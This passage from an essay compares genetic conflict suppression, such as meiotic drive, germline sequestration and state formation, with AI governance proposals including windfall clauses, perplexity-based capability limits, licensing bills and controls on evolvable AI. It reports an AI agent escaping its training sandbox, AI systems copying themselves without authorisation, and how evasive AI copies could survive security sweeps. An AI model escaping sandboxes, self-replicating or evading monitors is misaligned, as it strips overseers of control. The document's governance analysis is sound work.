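Scott and West's optimism therefore depends on suppressors barely reducing the fitness of the organisms that carry them. Their best evidence is a fruit fly gene called *nmy*, which destroys the RNA copies of a sex-ratio distorter called *Dox* before the cell can use them. They infer from this mechanism that the loss of fitness is negligible, which is plausible, but they did not measure it. Suppression can also be incomplete. Flies carry suppressors of SD on other chromosomes, yet SD persists at a frequency of a few per cent in many wild populations.

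### The veil of ignorance

In 1971, the philosopher John Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they would hold in it. They could not favour themselves, so they would have to choose rules acceptable from any position. A gene copy entering fair meiosis is in a similar situation, because nothing about it determines which sperm or egg it will end up in.

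The philosopher Samir Okasha examined the comparison in 2012 and linked it to the economist John Harsanyi's version of the thought experiment. Harsanyi's choosers have an equal chance of being in any position and pick the rules with the highest average welfare, whereas Rawls's choosers protect whoever is worst off. Harsanyi's version seems to fit genes better, since selection under fair meiosis favours whatever raises the average number of offspring and gives no special weight to the unluckiest gene copy.

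For genes, the veil of ignorance is a physical process that repeats every generation. AI developers, by contrast, know roughly where they rank, and a company with a clear lead gives up more by agreeing to share the gains than one in fourth place. The analogy is mainly useful for timing, because rules for dividing the gains are easier to agree on while the winner is still uncertain.

### Sharing the winnings and assisting the leader

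Windfall sharing is the closest counterpart to a fair draw. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as 1% of world output. Suppose the winner of a race would earn $100 billion above the threshold, and skipping safety work would raise a company's chance of winning by ten percentage points. The extra chance is worth $10 billion without the clause and $5 billion if the winner must give away half of the $100 billion. A company that expected skipping safety work to lose it $6 billion through accidents and damaged trust would skip it only without the clause. The result is the same whether the money goes to the public or is split equally among all the developers, because the winner still ends up $50 billion ahead of each loser.

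Sharing all the value equally would remove the gain from racing, but also much of the reason to build anything. With five developers, each would pay all of its own costs but receive only a fifth of the value it created. Genes avoid this problem because the burden of what one gene does falls on the whole organism, and so equally on its partner.

A company can also abandon a promise to share once it no longer wants to keep it. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything above that was to go to its nonprofit parent. Its 2025 restructuring removed the cap, according to The Elysian. A windfall clause would need outside beneficiaries who could sue to enforce it, because a company has the strongest motive to repeal the clause when it is close to earning the windfall.

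OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a careful project that was close to succeeding, and to assist it, is a different way to reduce the gain from racing. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, expressed the thinking behind it when he said the goal "isn't to be the ones to build it" (quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*). *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) commits OpenAI to less. Altman expects periods when the company will need to collaborate with "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further, but he does not promise to stop competing with them.

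Even a firm promise to assist the leader could make the race fiercer before the promise took effect. It gives a company that has fallen behind a reason to stop competing, but it also makes leading more valuable, because the leader gains its rivals' help. Combining the promise with windfall sharing would help, since companies that stopped competing would receive part of the profits.

### The proposal for common limits

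A capability limit would instead bar every developer from going past a certain point. OpenAI's leaders proposed such limits in November 2026, with perplexity as the main measure.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to assign probabilities to the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 2 is on average as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

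In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's own measurements on November 22 and argued that developers should use perplexity to inform shared safety standards. David Manheim (2026) quotes the central passage in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, or a perplexity of about 2. Under the proposal, developers would commit to stay behind a first limit until the ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

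On November 30, Sam Altman and Brockman built on this in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which can loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits would apply even to well-behaved systems, because a perfectly aligned AI vastly beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They call perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ" and would use it alongside other evaluations. The test for passing the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

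Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time in September, after an AI agent broke out of its sandbox, a closed training environment. The company said the pause had "a real competitive cost".

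The post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. It also gives the government no role, as Faisal notes, although Anthropic's Dario Amodei had published detailed proposals for legislation hours earlier. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the post a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too harsh, given Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70, but the limit does not restrain any company yet because none has accepted it.

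The proposal would most closely resemble fair meiosis if a safety milestone opened the next level to every developer at once. Each would then benefit from the others' safety research, and none could get ahead by reaching the milestone first. Developers would still race to qualify if each had to do so separately. Pachocki writes of "our ability" to monitor AI, which suggests a common milestone, but the second principle in the later post fits separate ones at least as well.

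### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but listed three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss.

One is that loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports these figures for OpenAI's models, with scores from Anthropic's internal version of a general index of capabilities:

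| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on this measure although they came out almost three years apart. A cap on loss at GPT-4's level would therefore have allowed most of OpenAI's progress in those years.

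The measure is also easy to game. Under a cap, a company would gain by making its model look worse. According to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), Kaplan argues that a developer could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss gets worse while the model stays as strong. Manheim thinks perplexity is harder to game than most alternatives, but accepts that a company could easily sabotage its score on a particular dataset.

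Honestly reported figures are also hard to compare. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word. Manheim explains that this lowers their perplexity per token, which would make them look closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI employees replied that it is easy to adjust for this.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this stage and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives a rough idea of how much progress would continue under a cap. Among open-weight models, capability at a fixed perplexity has risen about 52% as fast as at the frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading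 companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. The real effect would probably be smaller, because companies would move staff and computing power to whatever the cap left open. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that they could also use the time to find better training methods.

### Gaming as the counterpart of drive

Moving effort into reinforcement learning resembles what SD does, because the regulated step remains fair and the advantage comes later. SD destroys rival sperm after the chromosomes have separated equally, and a developer could stay within the pretraining limit and then gain its lead during reinforcement learning. Falsifying the loss figure is closer to biasing meiosis itself.

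Kaplan would close some of these routes by tracking three measures besides loss: a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A developer that inflated its loss would then still have to explain a high capability score. It might try to depress that score too, but customers would notice how good a released model was. Internal models have no customers, so the scheme needs the independent auditors that Kaplan wants inside the companies.

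Kaplan also sees these measures as complementing Amodei's proposal that companies wait a set number of days after training a frontier-advancing model before using it for AI research. A waiting period is closer to fair meiosis than a cap is, because it removes part of what a developer gains by finishing first. Auditors would still need to confirm that companies were waiting.

### Who would suppress a cheat?

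The counterpart of an unlinked gene is someone whom the cheating harms, who gets no share of the proceeds, and who can stop it for less than the harm it does. A cheating company's investors, employees who hold its shares, and suppliers whose sales grow with its success are more like the genes next to SD, because they share the proceeds.

Rival developers pass part of the test, since a company that secretly exceeds a limit takes business from those that respect it. But they cannot see that company's training data and, unlike genes on other chromosomes, they can copy its trick. If gaming the measure costs almost nothing, as Kaplan argues, copying the trick may well cost less than exposing it. The cabal could then grow to include most of the industry, which is the situation where protection is weakest in Scott and West's model.

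The public is the largest group that does not gain from cheating. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* said that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds for AI systems, but admitted that the company did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this. Part of the difficulty is that a suppressor gene benefits its own carriers directly, while a citizen who pays to expose a cheating developer shares the benefit with everyone else. If cheating costs 300 million people $10 each, the total harm is $3 billion, but none of them has a reason to spend even $100 on an investigation. Unlike the genes in Leigh's parliament, they need a government or some other body to act for them.

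Companies can also look ahead. A distorter gene tends to grow stronger until suppressing it becomes worthwhile, but a company can work out how much cheating its opponents will tolerate and stay just below that level. Making suppression easier lowers the level. If auditors had routine access to training records, for example, they could pursue violations that would not justify a lawsuit.

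## Germline sequestration and licences to train frontier models

Auditors can check the training records of five companies far more closely than those of a hundred, so a regulator might start by limiting how many companies train frontier models. Many animals have a similar limit, called germline sequestration, in which only a small group of cells set aside in the early embryo, the germline, can give rise to eggs or sperm.

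Even if a mutant skin cell leaves ten billion descendants, they all die with the animal, because none of them can become an egg. (The contagious tumours of dogs and Tasmanian devils are rare exceptions.) August Weismann proposed this division between germline and body in 1889. *Mutations in coral soma and sperm imply lifelong stem cell renewal* notes that it would explain why offspring do not inherit the cancers their parents develop.

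Most animals also go through a single-cell bottleneck, because each new body grows from one fertilised egg. If the egg carries a mutation for faster cell division, so does every cell of the young animal. The mutant cells have no normal neighbours to exploit, so the animal does badly and selection among animals removes the mutation. If bodies grew from clumps of a thousand cells, a few mutant cells could pass from parent to offspring indefinitely while their normal neighbours kept each body working.

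An early germline can also reduce the number of harmful mutations that animals pass on. Lanfear (2018), in *Do plants have a segregated germline?*, gives three reasons. Body cells probably mutate more because of the biochemical work they do, and an early germline keeps offspring from inheriting those mutations. Germline cells can divide less often, which leaves fewer chances to miscopy DNA. Selection can also favour keeping germline cells away from heat and ultraviolet light.

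A separate germline keeps mutations low only if its cells divide rarely, as the cells that become eggs do. If each division has a one in 1,000 chance of introducing a harmful mutation, a line of cells that divides 30 times has a 3% chance of picking up at least one, and a line that divides 400 times has a 33% chance. *Selection for Mitochondrial Quality Drives Evolution of the Germline* (Radzvilavicius, Hadjivasiliou and colleagues, 2016) puts the number of divisions behind a man's sperm at roughly 30 at puberty and 400 at the age of 30.

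### Why animals have a germline

The biologist Leo Buss gave the best-known explanation of germline sequestration in *The Evolution of Individuality* (1987). Cells in a body compete to get into the next generation. A germline ends this competition because a body cell can then pass on its genes only by helping its relatives in the germline. The theory also accounts for plants, which seem to lack an early germline. Their rigid cell walls keep selfish cells from spreading, so they have less need of one.

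The single-cell bottleneck already suppresses much of the competition among cells, which weakens the theory that the germline evolved to suppress it. If a body inherits a selfish mutation, all its cells carry it and there are no normal cells to exploit, so selfish mutants have to arise anew in every generation. Radzvilavicius and colleagues conclude that competition among cells could produce a germline only under narrow conditions, if at all. Michod's model of a germline gene shows that such conditions are possible in theory.

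They propose that the germline evolved to protect the quality of mitochondria. In their model, a cell with *M* mitochondria, *m* of them mutant, has fitness

*ω* = 1 − (*m*/*M*)².

A cell with 20% mutant mitochondria loses only 4% of its fitness, while one with 80% loses 64%. When a cell divides, its mitochondria are split at random between the two daughter cells, so one may get more mutants than the other. Over many divisions these differences add up, leaving some eggs with hardly any mutants. Selection can then act on the differences between eggs, although each division also adds copying errors.

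The model compares organisms that form their eggs and sperm after ten cell divisions with mutants that set them aside after three. Forming them late does better when copying errors are rare, because the eggs vary more, but setting them aside early does better when errors are common. Damage that builds up with time, whether or not cells divide, affects both kinds of organism and reduces the advantage of a germline. Making the organism more complex, by raising the number of tissues from one to eight, also made an early germline harder to evolve. Radzvilavicius and colleagues suggest that active animals acquired a germline when predation made their lives more strenuous, which increased the turnover of their tissues and so the number of copying errors.

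Lanfear objects that the model leaves out important mutations in plants. Plant mitochondria rarely change single letters of their DNA, but they often rearrange it, and plants also have chloroplasts, whose DNA mutates faster. If the model counted these mutations, it could predict an early germline in plants. The model also ignores selection among the mitochondria inside a cell. Colnaghi, Pomiankowski and Lane (2021), two of whom worked on the original model, included this selection in a model of mouse and human egg cells in *The need for high-quality oocyte mitochondria at extreme ploidy*. They found that it is important for producing good eggs, and their model predicts the observed frequency of mitochondrial disease in people.

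If the mitochondrial account is right, the germline mainly limits errors, and its restraint on selfish cells is a side effect. Germline sequestration would then not count as enforcement under Ågren and colleagues' definition. Both effects are useful for AI governance, since a licence could reduce honest mistakes as well as racing.

### Life without an early germline

In the standard view, a plant makes its germline anew from body cells inside its flowers, as Balboni, Schnittger and colleagues describe in *How meristems shape plant architecture in cereals*. Corals, sponges and flatworms also do not separate germ cells from body cells in the embryo. Throughout its adult life, the freshwater polyp *Hydra* keeps stem cells that can become either kind. In the reef-building coral *Acropora palmata*, a mutation that arises in the body can reach offspring through an egg or sperm, much as in trees,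 according to *Mosaic Accumulation of Somatic Genetic Variation and Estimates of Age*.

Lanfear doubts that plants fit this picture as well as biologists assume. Germline cells look different from body cells only late in a plant's life, but they could have been a separate line long before. Most plants have a group of slowly dividing stem cells near the middle of the growing tip, and by one estimate the line leading to a seed may divide as few as 100 times even in a long-lived tree. In one experiment on the small weed *Arabidopsis*, researchers used a dye that becomes visible only once a cell has divided. The dye soon showed in most cells at the growing tip, but in a few it showed only around flowering, perhaps because they had not divided until then. If so, *Arabidopsis* has something close to an animal's germline.

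Plants also have cells that cannot move, which prevents a tumour from spreading through the plant. Containing mutant cells can therefore partly replace control over which cells reproduce.

### Licensing as a germline

The AI counterpart of germline sequestration is a rule that only licensed organisations may train frontier models. Other companies could still build products on the licensed models, just as body cells do most of an animal's work without producing its offspring. A reckless unlicensed company could harm its own customers, but it could not train the next generation of models.

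If each of *n* training runs independently has a chance *p* of being reckless, the chance of at least one reckless run is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each run has a 1% chance (*p*) of being reckless, the chance that at least one is reckless is 63% with 100 unlicensed runs and 5% with five licensed ones. The five licensed runs would be as risky in total as the 100 unlicensed ones only if each had an 18% chance of being reckless.

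But the formula applies to individual runs, and a licence usually covers a company. If five licensed companies each carry out 20 runs, the figure returns to 63%. A sequestered germline that divides 400 times likewise still accumulates mutations. To get the full benefit, a licensing authority would have to approve each large run separately. It would also need another way to suppress competition among licence holders, who could still race one another, just as Segregation Distorter, a fruit fly gene complex, destroys rival sperm from inside the germline.

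The main weakness is that when only a few developers can train frontier models, each error affects more people. Similarly, a mutation in a liver cell affects part of one liver, while a mutation in an egg is in every cell of the offspring. Suppose each developer does one training run, each run has a 1% chance of being reckless, and a reckless run harms all of the resulting model's users and no one else. If developers have equal market shares, the expected share of users harmed is 1% with 100 developers (100 × 1% × 1%) and 1% with five (5 × 1% × 20%). Under these assumptions, licensing makes failures rarer but larger, without changing the average harm.

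Licensing helps much more if a single reckless run can harm everyone, for example by producing a model that helps someone start a pandemic. In that case, licensing cuts the chance of disaster from 63% to 5%. So the case for licences depends on which kind of harm one expects, unless the licensing authority also makes each run safer.

Licensed developers may also fail together. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five runs are reckless is one in ten billion. If all five rely on the same safety test, and that test has a 1% chance of missing a flaw that their models share, the chance of a common failure is 1%. An authority could reduce this risk by requiring developers to use different testing laboratories. A related problem appears in the mitochondrial model, where fewer lines leave less variety from which to select the best. Licensing would also mean losing whatever the excluded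 developers might have invented.

### From the first proposals to three bills

Markus Anderljung and colleagues discussed licences for frontier models in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), as one way to make developers comply with safety standards. OpenAI publicly supported licensing that year. CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes in *Toward a Federal Framework* how the federal government later worried about overregulation and opposed state laws on frontier AI. Most of the remaining agreement was on requiring developers to publish safety frameworks, documents that explain how they will handle serious risks.

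A licensing law must define which models it covers, and lawmakers have mostly done this by the amount of computation used in training. A common threshold is 10²⁶ operations, which appears in state laws and the draft Great American AI Act, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Ten thousand chips that each perform a quadrillion (10¹⁵) operations a second would take about 116 days to reach it. An authority can estimate how much computation a training run will use before the run starts, but can test a model's abilities only once the model exists.

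By May 2026, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, as Carvao (2026) reports in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*.

Three bills in Congress would go further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them as they stood on December 4. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ as follows:

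| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Sen. Schiff | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Rep. Trahan |
| Who checks the models | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations |
| Main requirement | Approval before release | Government safety standards, with tests before internal or public use | No binding federal safety standards |
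| Direct limits on the pace of development | No | Yes | No |

Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR as a full licensing regime, but developers would need a licence only to release a model, not to train one. It is more like honeybee workers eating eggs laid by other workers than like a germline, which prevents most cells from producing eggs at all. The difference matters if a model can do harm before release, as when an OpenAI agent broke out of its closed training environment.

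The SAFE AI Act comes closer to controlling reproduction. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, and CAISI could limit how fast capabilities grow or the inputs used to develop a frontier model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The Act would not restrict training to a fixed set of companies, but a strict limit on inputs could have much the same result. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs's reason for outside control: "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception." The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt models, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

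FRONTIER relies mainly on transparency. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the July version licensed only the independent organisations that check developers. It covered developers above certain thresholds of computation, revenue and spending, which the regulator could raise by rule. As training becomes cheaper, a regulator is more likely to need to lower them.

### Controlling how AI systems reproduce

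Szathmáry, who helped draw up the original list of major transitions, now calls for similar control over AI systems themselves. He published *Evolvable AI* in *PNAS* in April 2026 with the biologist Viktor Müller and the AI researcher Luc Steels. They warn that AI systems may soon meet all the conditions for Darwinian evolution and could then replace or dominate humans in a new major transition.

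They mainly distinguish between two scenarios. In the breeder scenario, people decide which systems to copy and what counts as success. In the ecosystem scenario, systems copy themselves in an open environment, and those that copy themselves best become common. An early example of the ecosystem scenario is Tierra, a simulation in which small programs compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved in it without anyone designing them, although the programs never left their closed environment.

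Breeding AI systems may not stay safe. People have bred cows for milk and dogs for their coats, and neither trait makes an animal harder to control. But developers select AI systems for intelligence, which can help a system deceive people or escape. A system can also be dangerous without human-level intelligence. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an account of the paper, explains that the rabies virus manipulates mammals without any intelligence.

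Imperfect control could make matters worse. Suppose a security program deletes 99% of ordinary unauthorised copies of an AI system, but only half of those with a trait that helps them hide. Out of 1,000 copies, ten have the trait. After one sweep, about ten ordinary copies and five evasive ones are left, so the evasive share has risen from 1% to a third. If the survivors multiply and the program runs again, about 96% of those left will be evasive. Antibiotics select for resistant bacteria in the same way. The three therefore want AI reproduction to stay under central human control that is "absolute and complete".

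### Is AI still domesticated?

The philosopher Maarten Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous but thinks it is much further away. He argues in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that companies, customers and regulators all select for helpful and obedient systems, which makes today's AI domesticated. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites its own code, keeps or discards its new versions mainly according to coding tests that people chose. The *PNAS* paper treats this program as a step towards the ecosystem scenario.

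Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had anticipated part of this. When developers publish a model, thousands of users can copy and modify it for their own purposes. Boudry quotes their remark that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". He answers that many independent breeders also produced dogs and crops, and that their different aims make it less likely that all AI systems will become selfish. He adds that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control.

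The chess comparison is weak because a chess program is no more likely to win if it evades its operators, while an agent with access to other computers can sometimes finish a task faster by getting around a restriction. Boudry seems right that people still do most of the selecting, but he accepts that some of them want systems that can attack others or slip past filters. A regulator would have good reason to control copying in that case too.

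Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) make a stronger argument about testing in *Reply to Boudry*. Breeders of complex AI systems can judge them only by their behaviour, and behavioural tests easily miss rare failures. If a system passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about three in 10,000 (at 95% confidence). At that rate, a million uses would bring about 300 failures, one of which might be catastrophic. They also point out that AI systems have already copied themselves without authorisation in experiments. They accept that evolution did not produce this ability, but think it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

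Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection against irreversible damage. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that precaution can do harm too, as when opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from burning fossil fuels. As for testing, breeders have always judged animals by appearance and behaviour, without knowing any genetics, but a badly bred dog can hurt only a few people, while a company can run millions of copies of the same model.

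The practical disagreement is smaller than it appears from the exchange. Boudry supports a ban on releasing AI agents that replicate themselves. He expects some to escape eventually, and he expects defenders to keep them in check with the help of well-behaved AI, much as antivirus companies have done with computer viruses for decades. If he is right, control over reproduction does not have to be perfect, though defenders would have to continue that work indefinitely.

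### When does a system become a lineage?

A regulator who accepted the distinction between breeding and ecology would still need to know when a product was moving from one to the other. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose assessing five properties:

- whether the system can copy itself or start new instances on its own;
- whether changes to its prompts, memory, tools or code persist and pass to later versions;
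- whether it can vary, for example by rewriting itself or merging with other models;
- whether rewards, users or markets favour some versions over others;
- whether it can act on the outside world through browsers, cloud services or robots.

The licences would require developers of powerful agents to keep lineage records showing what each version descends from, to sign each variant digitally and be able to revoke it, and to run shutdown tests they had specified in advance. Agents could not rent cloud computers or deploy themselves without supervision.

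These rules are sensible, but they contain no numerical limits, even though Rana and Singh set out to supply measurable thresholds. An ordinary coding assistant with a saved memory and a web browser already has at least two of the five properties, and arguably another because customers choose among its versions, so regulators would have to decide how much of each is too much. Self-copying is probably the best place to draw a firm line, since the other properties cannot produce a lineage without some form of copying. Lineage records could also help a licensing authority determine whether a dangerous product descended from a licensed model.

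### What breaks the barrier

A skin cell cannot enter the germline, but an unlicensed AI company can get around a licence in several ways, most simply by downloading a model whose weights someone has published. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model, copy it or train it further. Removing its safeguards takes far less computation than the original training, so it may fall well below any licensing threshold. The developer cannot recall the model once its weights are public. Digital signatures do not help much, because whoever holds the file can run it on a machine that does not check them.

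A licence could forbid its holder to publish weights without approval, and MONITOR's rule on releases might work this way. Such a licence would not bind foreign developers, and one published model is enough to supply everyone else.

Distillation, in which a company trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, does not require the stronger model's weights. The company can acquire part of the stronger model's ability for much less than the cost of developing it, and may leave out the safeguards. Licensed developers can look for suspicious customers, but they cannot stop providing answers because their business depends on selling them. Distillation is also hard to detect when a customer spreads the questions over thousands of accounts, since each account can look like a separate customer.

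Falling training costs also spread abilities beyond licensed developers, though more slowly, and no developer can prevent this. If the cost of training a model of a given ability fell threefold a year, a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost $333 million a year later, $111 million after two years and $37 million after three, which many companies could afford. If the cost fell tenfold a year, the model would cost $1 million after three years. Over the 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act's measures took effect, the cost would fall about fivefold at the slower rate and 32-fold at the faster one.

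A threshold of 10²⁶ operations stays effective somewhat longer than a threshold in dollars. Cheaper chips lower the price of a run without changing the number of operations, so only better training methods weaken the threshold. But if those methods reduce the necessary operations threefold each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ today will need less than 4 × 10²⁴ in three years. The authority would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each time it would have to either license more developers or forbid more of them to train. It could probably limit a given capability to a few developers for some years, which might be long enough to prepare defences against its misuse.

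In this respect AI developers resemble plants more than mammals, since a plant can grow flowers from tissue outside its normal reproductive line. Plants can tolerate this partly because their mutant cells cannot spread. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to make leaked models hard to run at scale, for example by requiring cloud companies to check who rents thousands of chips and why. A model small enough to run on a few privately owned machines would escape that check as well.

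## State formation, internal violence and treaties between states

A licence restrains an AI developer only if someone can enforce it, and within a country that is normally the state. The best-known argument for giving one body such power comes from the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651).

Hobbes imagines people with no common power over them. They are roughly equal, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by trickery or with help from others. They fight over goods and reputation, and out of fear, since each has a reason to attack before a neighbour does. Promises to stop fighting are useless, because whoever keeps a promise first is at the mercy of the others. Hobbes proposes that everyone give up the private use of force to a sovereign who punishes anyone who breaks the peace.

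Hobbes also asked why bees and ants need no sovereign, and answered that their private good is the same as the common good. He was wrong about honeybees, whose workers eat one another's eggs. But this limits the workers' reproduction without a ruler, which suggests that people might also be able to restrain one another.

### Restraint without a sovereign

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued in *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999) that hunter-gatherers have long acted together to stop any one man from dominating the band. They mock a man who tries, then shun or expel him, and occasionally kill him. Gintis, van Schaik and Boehm (2019), in *Zoon politikon*, list lethal weapons among the innovations that gave an advantage to people who could persuade others in a moral context. A spear makes a strong man almost as easy to kill as a weak one, so strength alone no longer secures power. Group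 punishment of this kind suits a band of a few dozen, where everyone knows who did what.

The biologist Richard Alexander extended the idea to law in *The Biology of Moral Systems* (1987). In his view, laws and customs such as monogamy limit how far one person's reproductive success can exceed another's. People then gain less by fighting their neighbours, much as genes gain nothing by competing under fair meiosis, and the group stays united against other groups.

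Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, thinks those other groups mattered most. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* (Nejad Kourki, 2025) summarises his book *Ultrasociety* as arguing that new military technologies, such as chariots and firearms, were the main reason cooperative societies kept growing larger. If this is right, people became peaceful within their own societies partly because they were fighting other societies, which is a discouraging precedent for AI.

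In *How institutions shaped the last major evolutionary transition to large-scale human societies*, Powers, van Schaik and Lehmann (2016) emphasise negotiation instead. They argue that successful institutions directly benefit both the people who follow the rules and those who punish rule-breakers, so enforcement does not depend on altruism.

The fishers of Alanya in Turkey had such an institution in the 1970s, according to Assadi in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* They limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for starting positions and moved along one spot each day. No outside power enforced the rules, but a fisher whose turn it was at a good spot had reason to chase off an intruder. AI developers could not easily take turns, because a company that gained a decisive lead would have little reason to give it up when its turn ended.

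### Homicide in Europe since the Middle Ages

If Hobbes was right, violence should have fallen as states grew stronger. *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* (Eisner, 2003) combines about 390 local estimates of homicide from before national statistics began with later national figures. The table gives annual homicides per 100,000 people. Brackets mark figures based on fewer than five estimates, and ranges cover different parts of a century.

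| Century | England | Scandinavia | Italy | European average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13th–14th | 23 | – | (56) | 32 |
| 15th | – | 46 | (73) | 41 |
| 16th | 7 | 21 | 47 | 19 |
| 17th | 4–6 | 12–24 | (32) | 11 |
| 18th | 1–2 | 0.7–3 | 9–(12) | 3.2 |
| 19th | 1.3–2 | 0.9–1.4 | 5.5–18 | 2.6 |
| 20th | 0.7–1.2 | 0.6–1.2 | 1.3–3.9 | 1.4 |

The average homicide rate fell about 30-fold from the fifteenth century to the twentieth. Better medicine explains only a small part of the fall. In New York in the mid-nineteenth century, about half of homicide victims died within a day, so modern hospitals might have saved roughly the other half. The true decline could even be larger than the records show, because many early killers never came to court. In Amsterdam, perhaps as few as one homicide in ten led to a trial.

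The early rates are rough. Oxford's rate of 110 per 100,000 in the 1340s represents fewer than seven killings a year in a town of about 6,000 people. Revised population estimates cut Hertfordshire's rate for the late sixteenth century from 4.4 to 1.4. The direction of the trend seems fairly secure, at least in northern Europe, but its size seems uncertain.

### How much the state explains

The timing partly supports Hobbes. In late fourteenth-century Zurich, a butcher named Welti Oechen stabbed another butcher who had called Oechen's family villains. The judges ruled it an honourable manslaughter, and Oechen paid the victim's family and lived respectably afterwards. Between 1480 and 1530 the city stopped accepting honour as an excuse. Across much of Europe, judges took over cases that families had once settled among themselves and punished killers more severely.

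But Eisner finds that coercion does not match the decline in homicide well. Some Italian cities had a police officer for every 145 to 800 inhabitants and remained violent. England had only a small armed force and a weak central bureaucracy, yet its homicide rate fell early. So did the rate in the Low Countries, a loose association of largely independent territories. Eisner thinks trust and a state that people regard as legitimate fit the pattern better than force does.

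Homicide also fell sharply in New England between 1630 and 1800. The historian Randolph Roth links this to growing solidarity among the colonists against Native Americans, the French and their own Catholic king, rather than to stronger courts.

Later figures also count against a simple link between violence and state power. England's homicide rate rose from 0.7 in 1950–74 to 1.2 in 1975–94, although the government had not obviously weakened. In *Modernity Strikes Back?*, Eisner attributes the wider rise in violence after about 1960 to changing cultural ideals about how to live. An AI regulator might likewise achieve little by hiring more inspectors if developers considered its rules illegitimate.

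### Violence before states

Comparing states with stateless societies should be the most direct test of Hobbes's argument, but the evidence is disputed. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker calculated from 21 archaeological cases that war caused an average of 15% of deaths in prehistoric societies. Ferguson (2013), in *Pinker's List*, objects that one case contains no killings, that six more should not count, and that the rest are unusually violent.

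The estimated rate of violent death at Jebel Sahaba, a cemetery in Nubia, depends heavily on how the evidence is interpreted. Excavators found pieces of stone that may have come from weapons in or near 24 of its 59 skeletons, or 41%. A specialist in ancient bones accepted only four violent deaths among 41 fairly complete skeletons, or about 10%. Pinker's list also includes a cemetery across the Nile with one likely victim, but a single killing is not evidence of war.

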